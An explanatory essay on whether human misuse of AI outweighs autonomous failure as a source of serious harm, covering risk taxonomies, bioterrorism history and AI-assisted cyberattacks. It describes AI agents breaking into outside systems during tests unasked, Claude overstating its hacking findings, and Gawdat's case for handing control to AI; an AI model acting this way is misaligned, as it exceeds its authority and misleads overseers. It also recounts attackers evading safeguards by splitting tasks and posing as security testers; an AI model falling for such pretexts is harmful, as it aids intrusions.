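# AI as a weapon: is human misuse the main route to serious AI harm?

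## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) think serious harm will come mainly from humans using AI systems against each other, rather than from AI systems acting on their own. These uses include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, propaganda, war and political repression. Others think the systems themselves are the larger danger, because developers cannot fully predict how they will behave, and a capable enough system could do great damage without being told to.

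Two break-ins illustrate the difference. In the first, a criminal tells an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, deciding the steps itself) to break into a company's network and steal money, and it does. In the second, an engineer gives a similar agent a routine software test, and the agent, after getting stuck, breaks into another company's server because the answer is there. The two companies may suffer equal losses, and their logs may look much alike. Arresting the criminal removes the cause of the first break-in. But nobody in the engineer's office wanted the second, so the remedy is to correct the agent's training or the access the engineer gave it.

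Research on the criminal misuse of AI took shape in February 2018, when Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones, and predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible, and make attackers harder to identify. Much of the later literature on misuse starts from their report.

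### Misuse, autonomous failure and structural risk

Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to harm others, and wants or accepts that harm. Autonomous failure means that an AI system causes harm through actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. The distinction depends on intention, not legality. A secret police force that tracks dissidents with face recognition is misusing AI in this sense even where the country's law allows it, and so is an army that bombs targets chosen with AI. This definition is broad, and misuse would be a smaller danger under one that excluded lawful warfare and policing.

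Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the field's prevailing division of risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risk, which is harm that arises from competition or incentives without a single culprit or malfunction. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. Their counterexample is the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. AI could create a similar danger if it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden submarines and missiles. Both sides would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis,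 which could lead to war even if no AI system fired a weapon.

One way to tell the categories apart is to ask how much the danger would have changed if one person had behaved differently. If a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer would have greatly reduced it, the case is misuse or accident. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. The answer can change as investigators learn more. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. But as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, and engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

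*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks by cause under four headings. Malicious use has an intentional cause. The AI race has a structural one, since competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous model. The cause of "rogue AIs" is internal to the system, which pursues a flawed goal or seeks power. The paper places autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race, but people who think of AI mainly as a weapon would count both as humans attacking humans. Sorting the same future harms by the paper's headings would therefore give misuse a smaller share than sorting them by intention.

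More recent schemes divide the risks similarly. Shah and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, named misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, has three categories, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. The table shows approximately how the schemes' categories match.

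| Scheme | Misuse | Autonomous failure | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs, some organisational risks | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Misuse | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

Autonomous failure thus includes both misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment, which worries people most, means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. According to *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the Google DeepMind scheme, a misaligned system takes actions that it "knows" its developer did not intend, while a mistaken one causes harm without recognizing it. The engineer's agent could be either. If it had information that the other company's server was off limits and went ahead anyway,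 that suggests misalignment. If it misidentified the server as part of the test, it made a mistake.

Loss of control is the extreme form of autonomous failure, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often never define control. Some use the phrase to mean that human oversight fails to constrain a system, and others to mean that a system actively undermines its overseers. Chin and colleagues would define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, even quite modest AI can cause some loss of control, and the potential for it has existed for a long time. But the definition is too broad for a comparison with misuse, because it also covers a population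 that loses some of its ability to set its own goals when its government deceives it with machine-written propaganda. Under the narrower definition above, that case counts as misuse rather than loss of control.

### How much harm counts as serious

Almost any widely used technology hurts somebody, so the claim needs a threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), provides a usable one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, used 100 people instead of 50, so the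 exact number is a convention.

Serious harm here means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from the statute, but the rest of its definition does not suit a comparison of misuse with autonomous failure because it leaves out some kinds of misuse. It covers only three kinds of conduct by a model: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes, such as murder or extortion, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal supervised closely would fall outside the second kind. The statute also exempts the lawful activity of the federal government, which excludes much of what an American army or police force might do with AI.

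In March 1995, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and, by the count of Hendrycks and colleagues, seriously injuring 5,800. The deaths alone fall short of the threshold, but the injuries take the attack far past it, so whether it qualifies depends on what counts as a serious injury. Some harms would not count toward the threshold at all. An influence operation, a covert and coordinated effort to change what a population believes or does, might swing an election without injuring anyone or damaging anything. Fraud poses a similar problem, because ten thousand small thefts can total more than $1 billion though none comes near that amount alone.

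Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or damage on a national scale. Existential harm is a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the obvious case, and Hendrycks and colleagues also include a permanent dystopia.

Aum Shinrikyo carried out its attack without modern AI, so the size of an attack is not enough to make it evidence about AI. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the best tools available without it. If a threat actor (a person, group or state that carries out or plans an attack) would have killed just as many people with a textbook and a search engine, AI did not cause the deaths. Senate Bill 53 has a rough version of the same idea, since it disregards information from a model that people can find in much the same form elsewhere.

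### Three versions of the claim

A person who calls misuse the main danger may mean one of three things. The timing claim is that misuse will cause serious harm before autonomous failure does. The harm claim is that misuse will cause most of the serious harm. The effort claim is that misuse deserves most of the money, talent and political attention that go into reducing AI risk. In conversation, people infer the second claim from the first and the third from the second, but neither inference is valid.

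In a hypothetical twenty-year period, criminals and armies use AI to kill 500 people a year whom they could not have killed otherwise. In the fifteenth year, AI agents that manage a national power grid shut it down in midwinter, against everyone's wishes, and 100,000 people die. The timing claim is true in this case because misuse comes well before the shutdown, but the harm claim is false because misuse kills only 10,000 people over the twenty years.

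Suppose instead that the grid failure kills only 1,000 people, so that misuse does cause most of the harm. A government has $1 billion to spend in advance. The first $100 million spent against misuse pays for better safeguards (the measures a developer uses to prevent or detect harmful use, such as refusals, account bans and restricted access) and saves 2,000 lives. Further spending on misuse saves nobody, because the remaining attackers have moved to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which no developer can monitor or withdraw. Each $100 million spent on preventing the grid failure saves 100 lives. The best plan therefore puts $100 million into misuse and $900 million into preventing the grid failure, even though misuse kills ten times as many people. With other numbers the effort claim would be true, but it depends on how many deaths the money can prevent, which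 can't be worked out from the number of deaths alone.

The harm claim also needs a rule for counting disasters that may never happen. Suppose misuse is certain to kill 20,000 people, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an autonomous failure that kills ten million. There is then a 99 per cent chance that misuse causes all the deaths, but the average death toll, weighted by probability, is 100,000 from autonomous failure and 20,000 from misuse. Two people could accept these numbers and still disagree about which danger is the main one, because one judges by the most likely outcome and the other by the average death toll.

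### Who holds which view

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, holds an unusually strong form of the harm claim. In an August 2025 interview, published in full in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he predicted a "human-induced dystopia using AI" that would last 12 to 15 years, with a clear downturn in 2027. He argues that every technology magnifies what people can already do, and that AI has arrived at a time when people's values are poor. He says cheap weapons spread power to small groups, and mentions the $3,000 drones that Yemen's Houthis send against warships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions. In his account, those at the top feel threatened and respond with surveillance and forced compliance. He used to believe people could change course, but now thinks the bad years are unavoidable.

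His remedy is to let AI take over. He thinks human control will cause more trouble than AI control, and that a complete handover would be humanity's "salvation". Burleigh (2025), in *AI is gutting workforces*, quotes him as wanting "the evil people at the top" replaced with AI. Until then, he wants governments to regulate AI's use, not its design. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports his analogy that one cannot design a hammer that drives nails but is unable to kill. Judging by the programme notes for a later interview, The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he still held these views in June 2026.

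Gawdat gives weak support to the claim about misuse. When his interviewer asked why the downturn should come in 2027, he pointed to geopolitics and to the money that lenders and arms makers earn from war. That is a judgement about people, and it doesn't show how much AI adds. Much of the dystopia he describes is lost jobs and concentrated wealth, which are structural harms. His remedy of handing full control to AI also assumes that the system would not be misaligned, which his opponents dispute, so someone can share his fear of powerful people and still think the handover reckless.

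The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, published a more systematic treatment in November 2024, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024). It considers how people might bring about an existential catastrophe with AI, and distinguishes scenarios of war, totalitarianism and decay. In the decay scenarios, society becomes steadily more fragile. One cause might be a lasting change in the offence-defence balance (how easy a technology makes attack relative to defence), if small groups could buy weapons that nobody can stop. The group's summary, *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, rates war as perhaps the most concerning. New technologies have often caused destruction through war, and AI-assisted bioweapons and autonomous cyberweapons look feasible soon, are relatively cheap and would be hard to regulate.

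The summary, however, argues only that people could still ruin the future with the systems they had even if researchers solved misalignment. That makes misuse sufficient for catastrophe but not more likely or larger than autonomous failure, so it establishes none of the three claims. The Center also counts reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as misuse. Under the definitions above, such a case is an autonomous failure if the reckless party wanted no harm and the system did something unintended.

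Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, takes a position between the camps. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in one country around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He lists five things: the country's own intentions, which he calls autonomy risks; terrorists and other rogue actors who use its inhabitants for destruction; a dictator or company that uses them to seize power; economic disruption; and the indirect effects of rapid change. Two of the five are misuse and one is autonomous failure, but this count does not show that he considers misuse the greater danger, since he lists autonomy first and says he does not mean to imply that any of the dangers is even likely. He rejects the argument that training will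 inevitably produce power-seeking machines, but regards misalignment as a real risk that is hard to address.

Amodei also has a product to sell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because the precautions it recommends match how Anthropic distinguishes itself from competitors. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere, and he had voiced most of the same worries for years.

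Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold the opposite view from Gawdat. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. They could accept the timing claim in full and still reject the other two, because criminals and armies can do great damage with systems nowhere near superhuman.

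## The argument premise by premise

The argument that misuse is the main danger has five premises:

1. Many people already want to harm others, so nobody needs a theory of how an AI system might acquire bad aims.
2. AI gives these people substantial uplift.
3. Misuse needs less capable AI than autonomous failure does, because a human supplies the goal, picks the target and corrects the errors.
4. Defences lag behind attacks.
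5. Autonomous failure will come later, is less likely or will do less harm.

Premises 1 to 4 could all be true and misuse could still be the smaller danger, because none of them concerns how much harm autonomous failure would do. Premise 5 compares the two dangers, but its three alternatives support different conclusions. If autonomous failure merely comes later, that supports only the timing claim. Even together, the five premises do not establish the effort claim. Premises 2, 4 and 5 depend on evidence about particular weapons, defences and AI systems, which the following sections examine. The discussion begins with premises 1 and 3.

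### Motive and ability

Premise 1 gives the argument an advantage over its rival, because researchers still disagree about why an AI system would want to hurt anyone, while nobody doubts that some people do. But Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote about 25 years earlier. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Motive and ability may therefore be negatively correlated, so that the people most able to kill on a vast scale are among the least likely to want to.

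There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei worries that AI will make this combination of skill and malice common. A model that guided an untrained loner through weeks or months of work would provide a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons to hold back. He considers biology the most frightening case, but expects the same problem in any field where great destruction now takes skill and discipline.

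Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei. He replies that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be able, whatever the correlation between ability and the wish to do harm in the population as a whole. The reply is sound, but it means that we can't tell from successful attackers whether the correlation exists. Failed plotters would be better evidence because they weren't selected for ability, but Amodei gives no figures for them.

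In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) raises a similar worry without assuming any correlation. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Even if Szilard had kept this secret, other scientists would soon have found it, and before long any inventive science student could have destroyed a city. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Scientists could not have known this before doing the physics, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky.

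Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't watch their populations closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from causing harm, and they have no reliable way to solve global problems together. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means something far above the threshold for serious harm, at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

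Even a tiny share of people willing to cause mass destruction matters if enough people have the means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a plague if they could. If 100 people have the means, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them would do it. If 100 million have the means, about 100 of them would. How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much it destroys. Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is a small atomic bomb, most cities might survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

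Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not measure the residual, the small fraction of people who would take almost any destructive action open to them. He finds it plausible that such people exist because human character and circumstances vary so much. That is a reason to think the motive exists, but it gives no basis for estimating whether one person in ten thousand has it or one in a hundred million.

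### Why mass-casualty attacks are rare

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes bioterrorism as historically extremely rare and feeble. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: the anthrax letters of 2001 and the programme run by Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo sarin attack. This record may be evidence against the premise that many people want to kill on a large scale, but the Forum essay attributes the rarity mostly to limited technology. It holds that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

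Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Asahara first claimed that he could avert a coming apocalypse, but later decided that his followers should hasten it. He seems to have changed his mind in 1990, after the group spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. The group had qualified people, including the head of its biological programme, who had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member who was a medical doctor.

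In 1990 members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a powerful poison, near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993 they tried anthrax, again apparently without harming anyone, although some members accidentally inhaled the material. The sarin attack of 1995 came from a separate chemical programme, which eventually replaced the biological one. Bleek reports that Asahara concluded from the failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

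Bleek relies largely on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues interviewed leading members of the cult for it, including some on death row. Bleek concludes that the group faced several obstacles, and that if it had overcome one, it would probably have been stuck at the next. But he blames the group's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further.

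Aum's history shows that an organised group can want mass death, fund attempts to cause it and keep trying through years of failure. The group lacked the ability, and premise 2 concerns whether AI would have supplied it. But one such group in several decades is weak evidence that *many* people have the motive.

The small number of attempts is hard to interpret. People rarely start projects that look hopeless, so there would be few attempts if many would-be killers had given up in advance, but also if there were hardly any would-be killers to begin with. Crimes that take little skill are more informative. School shootings show that some people want to kill strangers and don't much care what happens to themselves afterwards, though not that the same people would choose to start a plague.

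Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that bad actors may not do what AI makes possible. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Most disturbed individuals may also lack the patience for months of work, even with a model's guidance. In a footnote, he adds that murder follows fashions, citing the serial killers common in the 1970s and 1980s and the mass shootings that became common in the 1990s and 2000s. He sees no change in technology that explains the shift.

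The fashions suggest that a new means of killing can go unused for a long time, but also that one notorious attack could inspire others, as Bostrom expects would happen after a first nuclear attack by an individual. Amodei thinks the objection is too weak to rely on, because ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put a great deal of time and effort into an attack, and even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk of a major one if millions of people have the means for several years.

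Most criminals want money. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them, gains nothing if the victim can no longer pay. That makes mass killing by such gangs unlikely, but the financial damage alone could amount to serious harm. A gang may also shut down a hospital network for ransom even if it doesn't want patients to die. Far more people want money than want to cause an apocalypse, so premise 1 is better supported for financially damaging attacks than for deadly ones.

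States are more capable than any gang, but other states can usually deter them. Bostrom recounts that before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, especially on submarines, neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation. This deterrence depends on the submarines staying hidden, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about AI that could find them. Deterrence also fails when the victim can't tell who attacked, and it does little to protect a government's own citizens from surveillance and repression. Amodei is likely "substantially" more worried about powerful actors who use AI to seize power than about small groups who use it to destroy. Governments don't need an apocalyptic motive to seize power, and many have done so.

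### How many attacks to expect

The disagreement over motive becomes clearer in a simple formula:

expected successes = capable actors × chance of trying × chance of success

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people are capable of a certain kind of attack, each has a 2 per cent chance of trying it in a given year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. In an average year, 20 of them try and one succeeds. AI could change this result in several ways.

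| Invented case | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 capable actors, 2% try, 5% of attempts succeed | 1 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 2 |
| AI makes ten times as many people capable, and the newcomers are as willing | 10 |
| Ten times as many, but the newcomers are a tenth as willing | 1.9 |
| Ten times as many, and the newcomers are five times as willing | 46 |

The last two cases differ only in the motives of the 9,000 newcomers. If Amodei is right that ability and motive are negatively correlated, the newcomers will be more willing than the experts, and multiplying the old rate by ten understates the danger. If most of them are ordinary people who would never consider an attack, the tenfold increase in the pool hardly matters. Tests of AI models can help estimate how many people AI makes capable, but not how many of those people would act, which depends on their motives.

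The table also assumes that a newcomer who tries is as likely to succeed as an expert. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) question that assumption in *Who Should We Fear More*, which models deliberate biological attacks. In their model, an attacker must get through a series of independent steps. More powerful attackers are more likely to get through each step, but they are also much rarer.

Suppose a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an amateur has a 30 per cent chance, and there are 1,000 amateurs for every laboratory, all equally willing to attack. With ten steps, the laboratory succeeds about 35 per cent of the time and each amateur about six times in a million, so a successful attack is roughly 59 times as likely to come from the laboratory as from all the amateurs combined. With two steps, the laboratory succeeds 81 per cent of the time and each amateur 9 per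 cent, so the amateurs are collectively about 111 times as likely to be responsible. These figures are invented too, but the model in *Who Should We Fear More* shows the same pattern. A powerful actor is the likely culprit when an attack takes many steps, but weaker actors quickly become more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. On this account, AI that slightly improves an amateur's chances at every step matters less than AI that removes most of the steps.

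Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, later argued that people working on AI and biological weapons, including AI companies, concentrate too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Al Mauroni quotes their article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. States and terrorist groups already have some of the skills, so the risk from them may depend more on their chance of success than on the number of newcomers.

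Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed version of the formula in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack and, for one of them, asked nine security experts for two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the number of attackers, which made the largest difference in the invented example, is among the things experts are least sure of.

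No single factor accounted for most of the added risk across the nine models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar calculation that also includes how widely a developer releases an AI model. It multiplies that by the extra volume of attacks, the ordinary number of opportunities, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results for every route an attack could take. Because these calculations multiply their factors, overestimating any one factor tenfold on every route makes the total ten times too high.

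### Whether misuse needs less capable AI

Premise 3 starts from what an AI system would need to seize power by itself. It would have to be extremely good at work that confers power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. It would also have to make and carry out long plans, and understand how power over people would help it reach its goal. A system in human hands needs only the first of these, because its user can do the planning, break a large attack into tasks the system can manage, check the results and start again when something goes wrong.

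People can do a lot with a weapon that has no aims, as some older weapons show. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges even though it could not form a goal or change its plan. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, gathered the intelligence, chose the target and decided when to strike. An AI system could be far more useful than Stuxnet, and in many more kinds of attack, while its users still chose the target and the timing.

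*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an online essay written before the release of GPT-4, argues that people will use AI for harm before misalignment becomes a serious problem, which will happen only when systems produce work that humans can't fully check. Its premises are that progress comes in steps and that each new capability spreads from a research group to everyone else. The image generator DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, but when the freely available Stable Diffusion followed, people promptly made both. In the same way, the essay argues, people will have a very capable but not yet superhuman system before anyone has a superhuman one, and some will use it for harm.

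A system that can do something destructive when nobody wants it to should usually be able to do it when a malicious user asks, which supports the same order. One commenter on the essay imagined somebody who tells each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. That person would presumably succeed with a weaker model than it would take for a model to arrive at the plan itself while doing innocent work. But a model might refuse the malicious user, or fail to reveal an ability it has, and still cause the harm in another setting.

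Even if catastrophic misuse always becomes possible before an AI takeover, that order doesn't determine the length of the interval between them. Another commenter thought that a catastrophe of this kind would arrive "extremely close to ordinary AI risk", and that preventing it would add little time to solve the problem of control. The interval also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose, on an invented scale, that catastrophic misuse requires a system with a capability of 60 and a takeover by AI requires 70. If systems improve by 5 points a year, the interval is two years. At 20 points a year, it is six months, which is too short for most governments to pass a law.

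Premise 3 is more plausible for serious harm than for existential harm, because a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage requires a much less capable AI system than human extinction does. The essay argues that humanity has to survive deliberate misuse before it can face extinction from misalignment. A commenter objected that this matters only if misuse of weaker systems could itself cause an existential catastrophe, which the commenter doubted.

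The premise that misuse will cause serious harm before autonomous failures do is least plausible for mistakes, which are also autonomous failures. A system that misreads its instructions can do serious harm without making long-term plans or seeking power, as long as it controls something dangerous. The self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 could do neither. Bostrom gives an example from nuclear testing. American scientists expected a bomb they exploded in 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked part of the reaction. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Similarly, an operator who gives a mediocre AI system control of a power grid could cause serious harm before any criminal finds a system good enough to attack the grid. Whether mistakes or misuse cause serious harm first depends less on how capable the system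 is than on how much authority people give it.

The most widely applicable objection concerns agents. Human guidance is harder to supply than premise 3 implies, because it takes time and skill, and one person can direct only so many attacks at once. Attackers therefore have the same reason as ordinary businesses to want agents that plan, correct their own errors and work without supervision. Developers build these abilities for paying customers, but the same abilities let an agent do things nobody asked for. In 2026, agents broke into outside organisations during tests without being told to, so the dangers of misuse and of agents acting on their own already overlap in time, at least in hacking. A longer gap between the two is more likely when the attacker mainly needs expert advice and does the physical work himself, as with a biological weapon, because a model can give dangerous advice without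 being able to act on it.

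## What AI adds to cyberattacks

Premise 2 is that AI gives attackers substantial uplift. This is easiest to examine in hacking, because people who hack with a commercial AI model leave a record of their requests with its developer. Much of the published record comes from Anthropic, so most of the attackers in this section used its Claude models.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has four stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker looks for targets and works out which of their systems are connected to the internet. The attacker then breaks in, often with a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw that the victim has not patched. Next, the attacker moves around the network and collects more passwords until reaching something valuable. Finally, the attacker steals data or does damage, for instance by locking files or shutting down machines.

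AI mostly expands the reconnaissance stage of cyberattacks, when attackers survey possible targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, ran AI agents that surveyed foreign government networks around the clock. The group targeted about fifty organisations in all.

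AI helps attackers break in faster. The same hackers had AI agents search network equipment for unreported flaws, and one search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. AI also lets a few people break into many systems. Researchers at Amazon described a small group that used widely available AI tools to get into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries (Claims Journal, 2026).

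Moving through a network used to take skill, because every network is different and the intruder has to work out how each one is set up. An AI agent can do much of this work. It can examine an unfamiliar system, write a program to search it, run the program and try again if it fails. In the last stage, AI helps the attacker sort the stolen data, which now sometimes runs to hundreds of gigabytes.

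### What 832 banned accounts were doing

These examples don't show how common each use is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study excludes other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to match the user's actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

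Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 per cent) used it to write malware, and only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move around inside a network. The balance shifted slightly between the first six months of the year and the second. AI-assisted phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access, fell by 8.6 per cent, while the use of AI to list the user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent.

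Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm the user asked for, and the observed or potential impact. They add these components instead of multiplying them, so a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

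That rise is weaker evidence of growing danger than it looks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that part of it may come from Anthropic getting better at catching dangerous users. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the share could have risen without any more victims. The techniques themselves changed little, and the typical account used 16 of them in both halves of the year. If many accounts had scores just below the line for medium risk, a small general increase in scores would have pushed many of them over it.

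The 54 accounts that used AI to move within networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. But the scoring weights such activities heavily, which explains part of the gap. The study also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer. We can't tell from it what proportion of hackers use AI or how many of their attacks worked.

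The study's findings on skill are better evidence of how much AI helps attackers. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues think that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier. AI seems to have given unskilled users techniques they would otherwise have lacked, though asking a model for a technique is easier than using it successfully against a real company.

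### From adviser to operator

In the simplest kind of AI-assisted hacking, a person asks a chatbot to write a program and then runs it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the AI system ran the programs too. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

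GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools that were mostly free and widely used. One instance of Claude split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and assigned them to other instances. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The humans chose the targets, approved the step from reconnaissance to break-in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission.

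The percentage describes how the work was divided, so the humans may have contributed more than 10 to 20 per cent of the success. Claude often exaggerated what it had found. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group of Russian state hackers. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two manufacturers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular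 guests, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

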